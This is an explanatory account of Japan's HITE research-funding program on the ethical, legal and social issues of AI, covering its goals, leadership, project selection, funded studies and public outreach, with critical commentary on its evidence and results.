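# The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) program of Japan's RISTEX, 2016–2024

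## What was HITE, why was it set up and who ran it?

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem program, or HITE (人と情報のエコシステム), was a Japanese public funding program for research on how society and information technology, especially artificial intelligence, could develop together. The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a center of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), launched it on 28 April 2016. Its work ended two years later than first planned, on 31 March 2024 (RISTEX, *About HITE R&D Focus Area*). The program funded 24 research projects and gave ten small grants, called feasibility studies, for developing a proposal over about half a year.

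Jiro Kokuryo (國領二郎), a professor at Keio University, led the program throughout. His final activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2023), puts the direct cost at 787.5 million yen. That figure is the sum of the grants and excludes overheads and whatever RISTEX spent on its own staff and events. In the first call for proposals, JST (2016) offered host institutions up to 30 percent on top of each grant to cover overheads.

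JST is a national agency that mainly funds the development of new technology. RISTEX is the part that deals with social problems. RISTEX's brochure *Co-Production and Co-Utilization of Knowledge with Society* (2023) traces the center's origin to the Budapest Declaration of 1999, in which a world conference on science added "science in society and science for society" to the older aim of producing knowledge. A forerunner opened in 2001 and took its present form in 2005. RISTEX programs combine the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences, and involve people who live with the problem being studied, such as an ageing town or crime against children. HITE's subject was ELSI, the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, such as rules that arrive too late or a system built on values its users do not hold. In July 2019 it was still the only RISTEX program working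 on these issues.

### From an AI boom to a search for problems

The planners started from the AI boom of the early 2010s. Deep learning, in which software learns which features of the data matter, had become practical. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers. The Japanese media gave heavy coverage to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence in 2045, and the country's largest computing society devoted a New Year feature in 2015 to whether this "singularity" was thirty years off. In September 2015 a committee of the science ministry called for research on the ELSI of cyberspace that would include scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

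RISTEX had begun planning that January. Over about a year, its staff interviewed 72 experts, held three workshops and presented their ideas at a public forum in Tokyo on 17 February 2016. They brought a blank chart to each interview and asked the expert to mark on it, freehand, how a society full of AI would turn out. The vertical axis ran from pessimism to optimism, and the horizontal axis from small change to large. According to the interim activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2018), most of the experts expected large change, but whether they expected it to be good or bad depended on their standpoint.

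The chart is in JST's *人と情報のエコシステム* (2016), a set of slides for that June's conference of Japan's AI society. It has marks from a macroeconomist, a philosopher, a journalist, a professional board-game player and several AI researchers, among others. Some marks carry conditions, such as "with singularity" and "without singularity". The chart is worth little as a poll, because RISTEX chose the interviewees and the slide shows only 33 of the 72. The breakdown by profession (27 from the humanities and social sciences, 19 from information science and 22 from companies and elsewhere) adds up to 68, but the activity reports call 72 a cumulative count, so repeat interviews may explain the gap. Still, the chart is fair evidence for the modest point RISTEX needed to make, that well-informed people had no common picture of what to hope for or prevent.

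RISTEX concluded that, because the benefits and risks of AI were still unclear and people spoke of them in clashing images and metaphors, assessment by experts alone would not be enough. A wide range of people would have to point out possible problems early, while engineers could still change the design. RISTEX's programs at the time usually set out to solve a known problem, but it decided that this one would first find the problems and then look for responses. Kokuryo calls this a somewhat daring choice for the RISTEX of 2016. Disagreement among experts shows that they cannot settle the agenda by themselves, but it does not show that a larger, more mixed group would do better, which RISTEX had to assume.

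The program also depended on people changing their habits. Interviewees told RISTEX that engineers tended to avoid talking about risk, that humanities scholars feared engineers would use them, and that most of these scholars were far removed from policymakers. At a JST meeting in September 2015, one participant complained that sociologists thought about problems only after they appeared and gave no guidance beforehand. The planners concluded that Japan lacked the people, places and methods for this kind of discussion. Their own forum partly supported this conclusion. One audience member found it jarring that researchers and engineers gave most of the presentations while users and ordinary citizens were absent. Another asked who the "people" in the program's Japanese title were, and suggested starting with the sick, the old and the vulnerable.

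### The goal, *najimi* and the platform

The science ministry fixed the official goal in a notice of 11 April 2016. HITE was to work toward a society in which information technology and humans had reached *najimi*, by identifying the benefits and risks of the technology and feeding them back into both technology and institutions. The notice set two tasks:

1. Grasp and foresee the changes that information technology may bring, good and bad, put them on the public agenda and devise responses.
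2. Examine values, ethics and existing institutions in the light of new technology and policy, and offer a range of options for the direction to take.

Researchers were to treat the whole process, from spotting a problem through debating values to making a proposal, as a repeating cycle, and to build a lasting "platform" to support it. When Kokuryo restates this goal in his two activity reports, he adds a much less demanding alternative in brackets, which is to recommend that somebody build such a platform.

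*Najimi* (なじみ) is an everyday Japanese word that, in HITE's usage, means a state in which people and technology have grown used to each other and fit together. English has no neat equivalent, and the program never settled on a translation. The wording is "a familiar relationship" in the 2019 call for joint British-Japanese projects and "a harmonious relationship" on HITE's English website, while RISTEX's English page describes people and technology going "hand-in-hand". Kokuryo later found "familiar" a little too static for what the program had come to mean by *najimi*.

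HITE deliberately began without a definition of *najimi*, even in Japanese. Applicants had to describe what a society with *najimi* would be like, and JST's selection criteria included the clarity and soundness of that vision. The managers asked each project team the same question again when its project finished, and the program produced its own definition only at the very end. Kokuryo explains that people and society change along with technology, so a fixed ideal would have built in the very norms that the research was meant to re-examine. He gives the example of privacy, where how much disclosure counts as a violation depends on the service, the generation and the person's values. Starting with one answer would have limited the program to the problems which that answer made visible.

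Kokuryo grants that the choice to leave *najimi* undefined is debatable. Nobody can measure progress toward an undefined state. But the choice also left room for the program's idea of *najimi* to change. The diagram of aims in the first call listed keywords for *najimi* such as "human-centered" and "humans in control". By the second year, "mindfulness", "ethical" and "techno-animism" had replaced them. Researchers in several projects had meanwhile pointed out that a system that keeps learning after its release is never fully under human control. A definition written in 2016 would probably have centered on control.

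The thing HITE actually undertook to produce was the co-evolution platform (共進化プラットフォーム). "Platform" does not mean software here. JST took the definition from a book that Kokuryo had published in 2013: the tools and arrangements that give different kinds of people a basis for communicating and so help them to work together. HITE's version had three components:

- concepts, meaning shared terms and a sorting of the issues, so that engineers and lawyers, for example, can discuss responsibility without talking past each other
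- a community of people able to hold such discussions
- tools, such as methods for assessing a technology while it is still in development

The planners first spoke of the "socialization of technology", which suggests that a finished technology has to fit into a society that does not change. Under the later idea of "co-evolution", institutions change too. Developers hear early about likely social effects, while citizens, officials and managers learn enough about the technology to use it safely and revise their rules. JST wanted the platform to work as a steering wheel and not as an excessive brake. The program did not specify what the platform would look like in practice, although the managers discussed among themselves whether to build ELSI work into JST's large technology programs. JST said in 2016 that the platform would have to continue after HITE closed, because a society with *najimi*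 would take shape only then.

### Other Japanese bodies

Other Japanese institutions were also working on AI and society. The communications ministry had a council on the "AI network society", and the Cabinet Office ran one panel on AI and human society and another on principles for human-centered AI. A research institute under the economy ministry was studying AI's economic effects. The center for AI research at RIKEN, a large national research institute, had a standing group on AI in society.

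Kokuryo argued that HITE was needed because none of these bodies did the work it was meant to do. In his view, the councils discussed problems and produced lists of issues and frameworks, but needed continuing research to support them. The economy ministry's institute studied only economics. He thought Japan lacked work on ELSI that ran alongside technical development and reported back to developers and the public through a lasting platform. He limits this claim to Japan in 2016 and lists several centers and alliances abroad, including the Future of Life Institute and the Partnership on AI.

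The comparison was written by an interested party for his evaluators, and it is weakest on RIKEN, whose group was permanent and worked inside a laboratory that built AI. HITE blamed short-lived funding for the thinness of earlier Japanese work, which went back to a 1998 Kyoto University project on information ethics, yet HITE itself was planned to last six years. In practice, the bodies overlapped more than they competed. HITE's deputy head chaired a subcommittee of the communications ministry's council, Kokuryo presented the program to the Cabinet Office panel in July 2016, and researchers from the RIKEN group later won HITE grants.

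### Who ran it

Each RISTEX program has a program supervisor (領域総括), an outside expert who is responsible for it. Kokuryo, who held this post for HITE, came from business studies. He graduated from the University of Tokyo in 1982, worked for the telephone company that is now NTT, earned a doctorate at Harvard Business School and joined Keio in 1993, where he became a dean and later an executive director. His best-known early book, published in 1999, is about open architecture, or how firms divide a system into parts that others can supply.

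He also brought a thesis, set out in *人と情報技術の『なじんだ』社会の実現のための人文・社会科学* (Kokuryo, 2020), that modern institutions assume an autonomous, moral individual who controls artifacts and answers for the results. Intelligence that combines freely across networks unsettles that assumption, raising questions about who is responsible when a robot causes an accident and who owns what it makes. Liberal societies also expect individuals who pursue their own happiness to make everyone richer. But information gains value when it is joined to other information, an effect economists call a network externality. Kokuryo therefore asks, without answering, whether an information society creates and shares value better under collectivism, with China as the case that makes the question pressing. In a talk to JST staff in November 2018 he went further and said that China's centralized system suited data very well, and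 that humanity had to look for a new "cyber civilization".

Collectivism does not follow simply from the fact that data are worth more when combined, because that fact does not settle who should combine them or control access to them. Kokuryo seems to have come round to a similar view. In *情報技術と社会制度のアーキテクチャ*, a lecture given after HITE ended, Kokuryo (2025) compares a Chinese model, in which the state collects the data, with an American one built on giant platforms and a European one in which data stay where they are and trusted users get access under agreed conditions. He thinks the Chinese model would be hard to bring about in Japan, and he is working on a version of the European one in the city of Maebashi.

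Kokuryo's other answer was *najimi*, an everyday word for "getting used to each other". In a statement on RISTEX's English page, he writes that Asia has a tradition of seeing humans as part of the cosmos rather than at its center, and that this may affect how people accept information technology. His 2020 slides contrast a West that sees robots as tools or killers with a Japan that sees them as friends. The only source given for this contrast is a 2004 article, which is weak support for a claim about whole civilizations, but the contrast explains why a funding program made *najimi* its central aim.

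Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor in the University of Tokyo's law and politics school, joined as an adviser in May 2016 and became deputy supervisor in January 2017. Advisers (領域アドバイザー) are outside experts who help to select and guide projects. Twelve people held the role over the course of the program, and nine still held it at the end. RISTEX wanted a balance of industry, universities, government and citizens, and a range of subjects from economics to philosophy. Hitoshi Matsubara and Kazuhiko Kato came from computing, Koichi Kume from economics and Yukihiro Nobuhara from philosophy. Yasuko Kohno was a director of the Japan Consumers' Association, and Fumihiro Murakami worked at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank. Even so, most advisers held university posts. Most had also helped to frame HITE by taking part in its planning workshops.

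Two evaluation specialists, Kiyoshi Murata of Meiji University and Kumi Okuwada of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, joined the management in February 2020. They were separate from the evaluation committee, the RISTEX body of outside members that reviewed the program as a whole. RISTEX staff served as the secretariat and worked with Kokuryo and the advisers to run the calls for proposals and select projects. Kokuryo had final approval of each project's research plan, and he could adjust budgets and merge or close projects while they were running.

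## How did HITE choose its projects, and what did it fund?

HITE held four calls for proposals, one a year from 2016 to 2019. It received 190 applications for full projects and funded 24, about one in eight. The table combines the application statistics in the annex to Kokuryo's interim report with the 2019 figures and the list of grants in his final report. The averages cover direct costs only.

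| Call | Project applications | Interviewed | Funded | Success rate | Average grant (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 9.3% | 30.4 |
| 2017 | 55 | 19 | 6 | 10.9% | 34.9 |
| 2018 | 50 | 17 | 7 | 14.0% | 36.4 |
| 2019 (with the UK) | 31 | 29 | 6 | 19.4% | 24.1 |
| Total | 190 | 75 | 24 | 12.6% | 31.7 |

The success rate roughly doubled. Up to 2018 it rose mainly because HITE made one more award each year, and in 2019 because far fewer people applied to a call open only to joint British-Japanese projects. The 2019 grants look small because British funders paid for the British half of each project separately.

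In the first call, JST told applicants to expect between a few million and ten million yen a year, with a ceiling of about 20 million. Isamu Yamamoto, a labor economist at Keio, came closest to that ceiling, with 67.0 million yen over three and a half years. The two smallest grants, for studies of the philosophy of AI and of how patients handle medical information, were about 15.9 million yen each. Most budgets stayed as planned, but four of the 2018 projects later received another 20.3 million yen in total.

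### How selection worked

JST opened the 2016 call on 14 June, held briefings in Tokyo and Kyoto, and closed it on 5 August. Kokuryo and the advisers reviewed the written applications on 13 September and interviewed applicants on two days in early October. Kokuryo then met the likely winners to discuss conditions. He told them that papers and conference talks were not enough, and that he expected them to put issues on the public agenda, propose policies or report back to developers. The first projects began in November. The next two calls followed the same steps.

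JST excluded projects that only developed AI, robots or connected devices. Teams had to include RISTEX's usual mix of disciplines and work with the people affected. The main test was whether a project would help build the co-evolution platform. RISTEX announced at the briefings that this would take priority, and the application form had a box for explaining how the project would help. If a proposal failed this test, reviewers rejected it without assessing it further.

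HITE wanted research on the problems that information technology causes, but many first-year proposals were plans to solve social problems with it, and these did not fit. The application form offered six themes, of which applicants could choose two. Of the 67 applications for projects and feasibility studies, 50 listed the platform itself, 29 listed human-centered technology development, and only 5 listed law. Choosing a theme did not make a proposal suitable. A later project by Koji Kitamura, of a national research institute, was closer to what HITE wanted. His team worked with AI that monitors people in care homes, and studied how staff come to trust such a system too much or too little.

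The confusion arose partly because HITE's list of themes included technology development, even though the program departed from RISTEX's usual problem-solving programs. In his interim report, Kokuryo concedes that some of the advisers were also confused until he explained the purpose during the review.

The applicants were also a narrow group for a program meant to hear from all of society. Companies, nonprofits and local governments could apply, but 159 of the 183 applications in the first three years came from universities, and women led 30.

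### A narrower subject and a missing category

For 2017, Kokuryo's team rewrote the call. Machines were increasingly learning and making judgments without their makers' direct involvement. Projects now had to deal with the social issues that arise when this forces a basic rethinking of the human role in systems of people and machines. Pure software counted as a machine, and applicants could also ask whether a machine can be autonomous at all. Five categories replaced the old themes:

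- methods for feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology
- methods for improving people's understanding and use of technology
- ways for policymakers and businesses to adapt rules and management to technical progress
- communities of people who take part in dialogue between technology and society
- shared concepts on which to base that dialogue

Most of the old themes were fields of study, such as law, education or economics. A researcher could choose one without explaining what HITE would get from the project. The new categories were parts of the platform, so choosing one meant promising to produce something HITE needed. Kokuryo reports that later applicants understood the program better. The rise in interviews from 10 to 19 fits his account, although the managers may have decided to interview more people.

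Only 11 percent of the 2017 proposals were for communities for dialogue, and HITE funded none of them. Kokuryo preferred to wait for the next call rather than force a choice. In 2018 he asked specifically for this kind of project, and RISTEX staff contacted researchers in the areas HITE had not yet covered. The category went from the least popular of the five to the most.

HITE already knew the people behind the project that filled the gap. Masahiko Shoji of the International University of Japan led it, and his team included Arina Tsukada, an editor who produced HITE's booklets and website and had thought of the program's name. Kokuryo openly explains that her booklets had already brought projects together, and that he had struggled to find a team that could gather HITE's results and present them to the public. The reason is sensible, but an outside team could hardly have matched Tsukada's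 knowledge of what the managers wanted. The project ran until HITE closed, and its budget grew from 35.6 to 46.5 million yen.

### Second chances

HITE also made ten feasibility grants in 2016 and 2017, averaging 2.6 million yen. Only two of the 24 applications for these grants succeeded. The other eight grants went to people who had applied for a full project. In practice, the managers used feasibility studies mostly to keep promising but flawed projects going for another year.

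Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher then at Shumei University, wanted to work out who is responsible when an AI system's decision does harm: the developer, the user, the system itself or perhaps nobody. He planned to draw on law, education and the history of ideas, and almost everyone on his team came from the humanities. In 2016 HITE gave him 3.0 million yen for a feasibility study and asked him to bring in AI researchers. He did so, and in 2017 he won 20.0 million yen for a full project. Kokuryo considers the second proposal closer to the technology as it was being developed.

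The proposal from Ryuma Shineha, a researcher on science and society at Seijo University, had a different weakness. He planned an online forum where experts and others would identify the social issues raised by new information technology. According to his team's report on the feasibility study, published by JST, the advisers doubted that the method would work for information technology and asked how he would persuade specialists in that field to take part. The team therefore looked for a concrete case to study, asked specialists whether anonymity would encourage them to take part, and tried to explain why Facebook would not work just as well. Shineha applied again in 2017 with a case, molecular robots (tiny machines made from biological molecules), and won a full grant.

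Five of the ten feasibility studies led to full projects. Two other 2017 winners had been rejected outright the year before and revised their proposals after reading the reviewers' comments. Five of the six projects funded in 2017 were therefore second attempts, as were seven of the 18 funded by the end of 2018. The changes to Matsuura's team and Shineha's plan are good evidence that feedback improved proposals. The overall numbers are weaker evidence, because the reviewers had picked out the most promising applicants, some of whom might have succeeded the next year without help.

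### The joint call with Britain

HITE would normally have stopped selecting projects in 2018. The idea of a joint call with Britain dates to December 2017, according to the UK Science and Innovation Network's *SIN Japan assists first ESRC-JST Joint Call for £3m on AI*, a British government account. Tony McEnery, then acting head of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), visited Japan that month and found that funders in both countries were interested in AI's effects on society. On 27 September 2018 RISTEX and the ESRC held a workshop in Tokyo, where seven researchers from Britain and ten from Japan looked for common topics. The Arts and Humanities Research Council then joined RISTEX and the ESRC. Both councils are part of UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder.

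In its notice to applicants, JST (2019) said that HITE's earlier work had revealed differences between Western modernism and Japanese tradition in how people think about human autonomy and machines. JST wanted comparative research that would help build forms of governance acceptable to both sides. Kokuryo (2020) writes in *Comments from Jiro Kokuryo, supervisor, on project adoption* that Britain suited this purpose because, like Japan, it is a democracy that values human rights and freedom, but it has a different history and culture. A comparison of two countries cannot easily show that such broad traditions cause the differences it finds.

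The Japanese side reviewed the 31 applications on paper and interviewed 29 of the teams. All 29 then went before a joint panel in London, which chose six projects. Each country supplied four assessors and a chair. The Japanese assessors were Kokuryo, his deputy Shiroyama and two advisers.

The British councils contributed £2.4 million and JST 180 million yen, according to WiredGov's *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020), a copy of the British funders' press release. ISBE's *Pre-call Announcement* had listed a British budget of £2 million. JST's share was worth roughly £1.25 million at the time, so Britain paid about two-thirds of the total. Kokuryo's final report lists only 144.6 million yen for the six projects, probably because it leaves out overheads.

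To accommodate these projects, JST extended HITE from six years to eight. The projects began in January 2020 and were due to last three years. COVID-19 soon stopped travel and restricted meetings, a serious problem for research that compared two countries, so the teams moved their discussions online. Five of the six projects ran nine to twelve months over, and the other ran three months over. As a result, five had not yet given their final reports when Kokuryo completed his own in December 2023.

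### What the 24 projects studied

The projects fall into five broad groups by subject.

| Subject | Project leaders | Total direct cost (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and responsibility | Shinpo, Yoshida, Matsuura, Asada, Sumida, Inatani | 203.0 |
| Foresight, dialogue and basic concepts | Ema, Washida, Shineha, Konagaya, Suzuki, Osawa, Shoji | 198.8 |
| Work and the economy | Tanaka-Ishii, I. Yamamoto, Nagase | 138.1 |
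| Personal data and privacy | Shibasaki, Hasida, Nakagawa, Mantello | 126.5 |
| Health, care and well-being | Ando, Bito, Kitamura, B. A. Yamamoto | 95.2 |

Projects on law and responsibility received the most money. Takako Yoshida's team used psychology and brain science to study why people sometimes feel that they caused an accident when a machine did, and so accept blame they do not deserve. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, proposed three levels of machine autonomy, based on whether a system has goals and can rewrite them. His team planned to suggest a legal treatment for each level and to test its ideas in a mock trial with an android. In two of the joint projects, Mihoko Sumida and Simon Deakin of Cambridge studied AI in legal systems, and Tatsuhiko Inatani and Phillip Morgan of Cardiff studied how to divide liability when people and autonomous machines act together.

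The second group dealt with how to spot problems early and discuss them. Yuichi Washida's team wrote scenarios for Japan around 2040, using a method meant to catch abrupt changes that ordinary technology forecasts miss. Hirotaka Osawa studied how science fiction had influenced AI research and brought writers and researchers together to create new stories about the future. Akihiko Konagaya, who came from the engineering side of molecular robotics, worked on ethical guidelines for his field with Shineha's help.

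Isamu Yamamoto planned to study work by surveying workers across Japan repeatedly and combining the results with case studies of early users of new technology. Nobuko Nagase and Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford focused on unpaid housework. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Social Scientists secure two awards to explore effects of AI*, they planned to extend existing forecasts about the automation of paid jobs to chores and care at home, and to ask how willing people would be to have these automated. Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii compared real text and market data with AI-generated data to see whether both follow the same power laws, which are regular relationships between the size of something and how often it occurs. She also examined what any difference would mean for investors who rely on AI.

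New European data protection rules, in force from 2018, prompted two projects on how individuals could collect and control the data that companies hold about them. Two joint projects compared British and Japanese attitudes, one to privacy and trust and the other to AI that reads people's emotions in cities. In health, Seiji Bito treated the hospital as a small-scale model of the information society. He started from the observation that more detailed information about a risk can leave a patient more anxious and no better able to decide.

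None of the projects on the list focused on schools. Education was one of the themes in 2016, but it attracted few applications, and a feasibility study on robots for teaching and childcare did not lead to a project. No project directly targeted generative AI either. HITE chose its last projects three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Kokuryo counts generative AI among the tasks left for a successor.

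### Grantees in government and business

Kokuryo's final report includes a table of eight researchers' roles in government, companies and other organizations, which he cites as evidence of how HITE's results spread. Some of these roles began before the researchers' HITE funding, which weakens that evidence. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and Fumio Shinpo of Keio both took up roles on the communications ministry's AI council in October 2016, a month before their HITE grants began. Tomohiro Inoue, a member of Shinpo's team, joined one of its subcommittees at the same time. So did Isamu Yamamoto, who received no HITE funding until a year later. Hiroshi Nakagawa joined the ministry's panel on AI governance 14 months before his project started.

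They cannot have earned these positions through HITE's research. More likely, HITE and the ministry drew on the same small group of experts. Ema, Inoue and Yamamoto all sat on the subcommittee that Shiroyama chaired.

Nakagawa later became deputy chair of a competition authority study group, in July 2020, and Ema joined the government's AI Strategy Council in May 2023, three years after her project ended. HITE may have helped them get these appointments, but both were advising the government before their grants began.

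The case for Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, is stronger because his advice matched his research. He had worked on liability for AI accidents in Asada's project since 2017 and later led one of the joint projects. In August 2020 he spoke to an economy ministry panel about redesigning legal liability, and Kokuryo reports that the government adopted and developed his proposals on law and governance. Washida's influence was on business. He ran workshops on his forecasting method for Panasonic, Hitachi and other companies, and told HITE's managers in 2018 that his project had brought him many more requests from companies and public bodies.

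## What did HITE do besides giving grants?

Kokuryo and his advisers stayed involved in the projects they chose, a practice RISTEX calls "hands-on management". It began at the interview before each award, where Kokuryo asked teams to turn their findings into concepts or methods that others could use, and to keep in close touch with the managers and the other teams. Each team then wrote a research plan that addressed the weaknesses reviewers had found in its proposal. Progress meetings helped shape the next year's plan. When a team seemed unsure of its direction, the managers met its members and sent written comments.

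HITE also assigned two or three advisers to each of the 18 projects from the first three calls. They went to the team's study meetings and events. Some knew the project's field, and others could advise on how to run a project.

Until the pandemic, the managers and all the teams went on a retreat once a year. At the first one, an official from the science ministry reported on AI policy. At the next, they tried to work out what HITE should leave behind. While a panel spoke, the audience held a second discussion on Slack, a messaging service, where specialists among them also answered questions. For HITE's last year, Kokuryo planned a joint retreat with a newer RISTEX program on ELSI and a research group on genome ethics, to pass HITE's contacts on to them.

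### What advisers and grantees thought

In 2018 RISTEX commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering, a research foundation, to survey HITE's advisers and project members online. All 11 advisers and 49 of the 57 project members replied. Of the members who replied, 38 said HITE's activities had affected their work on the project, 11 clearly and 27 to some extent. Members could pick up to three activities that had mattered most, and they chose retreats most often (21 of the 83 choices), followed by contact with assigned advisers (12) and progress meetings (9).

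These figures are probably biased in favor of HITE, especially its retreats. HITE's own staff picked the 57 people. Apart from the project leaders, the staff chose mainly members who had attended the last two retreats or joined the program's mailing list. People who had stayed away because they found the retreats useless were less likely to receive the questions.

Kokuryo's use of the survey also needs some care, because in both activity reports he attributes to project members two remarks that the Institute lists among the advisers' answers. The advisers were in effect praising their own work when they said that the retreats allowed discussion that written plans could not, and that the slight tension advisers brought to project meetings was welcome.

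Some project members were much more critical. One could not understand why RISTEX did not value academic research. Another complained that formal greetings and small talk at the retreats wasted many researchers' time, and a third suggested replacing the talks with posters so that people could work together. Several wanted practical help, such as meetings with officials and regulators. The harshest critic wrote that the managers did not know who would use each project's results, and that HITE differed little from an ordinary research grant because it only encouraged projects to cooperate.

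Other answers partly support this critic's view. When the Institute asked project members who would use or benefit from their results, it found most of the replies vague. Only 9 of the 49 thought they were doing enough to reach these people, and another 29 were doing something but not enough. In his interim report, Kokuryo conceded that HITE was still weak at combining its results and getting them to users, and he considered setting up a working group or adding advisers.

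The advisers also had complaints, although all 11 were satisfied, at least on the whole, with communication among the managers, and 10 named the regular program meetings as one of the most useful channels. One pointed out that they had no material for judging the whole program's progress objectively. Three said they had little contact with their assigned projects. Others wrote that advisers to the same project rarely talked to each other, and that part-time advisers were limited in what they could do. Kokuryo agreed in 2018 that the system needed to be reexamined, but his final report repeats only the praise for it.

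### Joining separate projects

HITE's managers also looked for projects that could help each other. Akihiko Konagaya and his fellow engineers were developing molecular robots, which might one day enter the human body or be used as weapons. At a conference in the United States, Konagaya had seen researchers study the ethics of a technology while engineers were still developing it. He looked for someone in Japan to do this for his field and found nobody. Ryuma Shineha's team had worked on the social effects of genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, and still needed a case to study. After the two men applied separately in 2016, HITE introduced them at a meeting with advisers present, which led Shineha to choose molecular robots. The guidelines that followed left researchers in the field to govern themselves.

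Three of the projects chosen in 2017 studied who is responsible when AI causes an accident, from the standpoints of psychology, philosophy and law. On 26 November 2017 HITE brought together Takako Yoshida, Kazuya Matsuura and Tatsuhiko Inatani, the criminal law scholar on Minoru Asada's team. Their conversation appears in the program's second booklet, RISTEX's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.02*.

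Inatani questioned the assumption in modern criminal law that people with free will control the things around them, so whoever could have controlled a danger must answer for it. He argued that nobody fully controls a system that keeps learning, and that brain research suggests people always act under the influence of their surroundings. Yoshida described someone wearing a robot that adds to their strength. Over time the wearer comes to feel that the machine is part of their body and that they alone control it, and so may accept blame for the machine's fault. A wearer could also blame the machine for their own mistake, and an onlooker would find it hard to tell which was at fault.

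Matsuura said that blaming someone assumes they could have acted differently, and that not every society has relied on that idea. In ancient Greece and Rome, when a slave committed a crime, the master had to pay. This example goes further toward solving Inatani's problem than the doubts about free will do, because it shows that a society can decide who pays for harm without first establishing who controlled the act. Modern law similarly makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of negligence. Criminal punishment is a harder case, because it expresses blame as well as settling the cost.

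The advisers thought this work could lead to a policy proposal. In June 2018 they met Asada and Inatani and agreed to concentrate on self-driving cars. In August Shin Nakajima, of the National Institute of Informatics, explained to Inatani and the advisers how machine learning changes the way engineers build systems. On 19 November HITE and a Nagoya University team working on automated driving held a larger meeting of about 80 people, including JST's president, lawyers and government officials.

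Hidenao Kawai, who headed an institute concerned with standards for automated driving, spoke about safety rules for Level 2 and Level 3 cars. At Level 2 the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it can no longer do so. A year earlier, Yoshida had worried that few people understood what they would have to do at Level 3. Inatani presented his ideas on criminal law, and Matsuura raised some doubts about dividing responsibility. According to Kokuryo, the managers learned where government policy stood and got a sense of whether HITE's long-term proposals were realistic, but he does not claim that the meeting changed any rule.

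Both links worked because the teams had a reason to cooperate before HITE introduced them. Konagaya needed ethicists and Shineha needed a technology, while the other three teams were asking the same question. Cooperation was harder elsewhere, and one member told the Institute that projects set up with separate missions had trouble finding a place to start.

### Booklets, manga and an exhibition about death

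HITE's managers believed that official language put researchers off. Kokuryo writes that nobody becomes curious when asked how to contribute to "Society 5.0", the government's name for the data-driven society it wants to build. RISTEX therefore hired the editor Arina Tsukada to describe its research problems in more interesting terms. Her free booklets featured conversations between researchers from different projects.

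RISTEX's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01* contains a three-way conversation, two interviews and a list of projects, a format that later volumes followed. The conversation, held in January 2017, is also online as RISTEX's *To the Future of People and Information Technology*. The speakers were Arisa Ema, the adviser Toru Nishigaki and Dominique Chen, an entrepreneur working on a HITE project about well-being. Chen said he would welcome Ema's help with his project because of her experience with dialogue. Nishigaki wanted HITE to hear from engineers working on real products, but admitted they had little time to think about social effects.

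Ema also objected to *najimi* itself. She said that if people get too used to a technology, it becomes invisible, and they need some way to keep examining it. This is a serious problem for a program that aims at familiarity, since people may stop questioning a harmful system because they are comfortable with it. To its credit, HITE included the objection in its first booklet. The second booklet spread on social media and went to a second printing.

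From 2018 Masahiko Shoji's communication project took over the booklets. Under the name HITE-Media, it also made websites and manga and held a "manga hackathon". Its best-known work was END, an exhibition about death and technology held on 3–14 November 2021. The organizers used newly drawn short manga, panels from existing manga and works by artists to ask what should happen to the searches, purchases and location records a person leaves behind, and whether AI should produce "new" works by a dead artist or let mourners meet a simulation of the person they lost. They chose death as the theme because it comes to everyone, so visitors would see the questions as their own.

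Tokyu, a railway and property group, staged an updated version from 27 May to 8 June 2022. It drew nearly 10,000 visitors, far more people than a research program usually reaches. We cannot tell from the attendance whether visitors changed their minds, or whether their reactions reached the people who design such services.

### Symposia and seminars

HITE planned one public symposium a year from fiscal 2017, but the pandemic broke the series:

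- On 14 March 2018 the first symposium dealt with designing a society in which people and AI evolve together. Its panels asked whether AI really makes people happy, how ELSI research can help new technology, and who is responsible for what AI does.
- The second, in fiscal 2018, was about people who hand their choices over to AI and data.
- The third, planned for fiscal 2019, was to reconsider humanity's place in the natural world. HITE cancelled it because of COVID-19 and published a three-way conversation instead.
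- On 3 December 2023 "HITE RE-UNION!" brought researchers back to a physical venue for the first time in four years, to look back over the program and make proposals for the future.

The first symposium filled up about two weeks after HITE announced it, helped by an advertising feature in the weekly magazine *AERA*. Nearly half the audience came from private companies. HITE put a full transcript online and linked to it when advertising the 2018 call for proposals, so possible applicants could also learn from the symposium what HITE was looking for.

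During the pandemic HITE turned to Academyhills, an adult-education business of the property developer Mori Building. Many Academyhills members were businesspeople, whom RISTEX had seldom reached. The two organizations held eight online seminars: six between October 2020 and March 2021, one in October 2021 and one in November 2022. HITE's researchers and advisers spoke alongside businesspeople, artists and writers. At one seminar, speakers drew on Indian, Japanese and Greek philosophy to discuss cyborgs and the soul. Other seminars covered nursing care, "post-truth" and science, control over personal data, and what is left for human scientists to do as research becomes digital.

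### Ethics work with brain researchers

Kokuryo describes two partnerships with JST technology programs as trial runs of the co-evolution platform. The first was with a brain-AI project led by Yuji Ikegaya under ERATO, a JST scheme for ambitious basic research. Ikegaya's team was putting chips into rats' brains so the animals could sense things they normally cannot. It also planned to decode hidden information in the brain and feed it back, to connect brains to the internet and household appliances, and to share information between several brains. The reviewers who selected the project had said it needed thorough work on ELSI. In July 2019 the JST department in charge asked RISTEX for help.

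HITE's advisers hesitated because the public might assume that ethics was now HITE's job, not the brain researchers'. Critics might also see the partnership as a way to shield the researchers from criticism. The two sides therefore agreed on written guidelines before starting. They would remain independent and split the costs, and the brain researchers would learn to think about the ethics of their own work. The partners would spend some time getting to know each other's work before deciding whether to go on to a full study. They later put the results on the ERATO project's website to make clear that the ethics work was that project's own.

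The second worry remained after the guidelines were written, because one of their stated purposes was to increase public acceptance of the technology. That is close to what the advisers feared critics would accuse them of. A partnership with that purpose needs to be especially open to concluding that some research should not go ahead.

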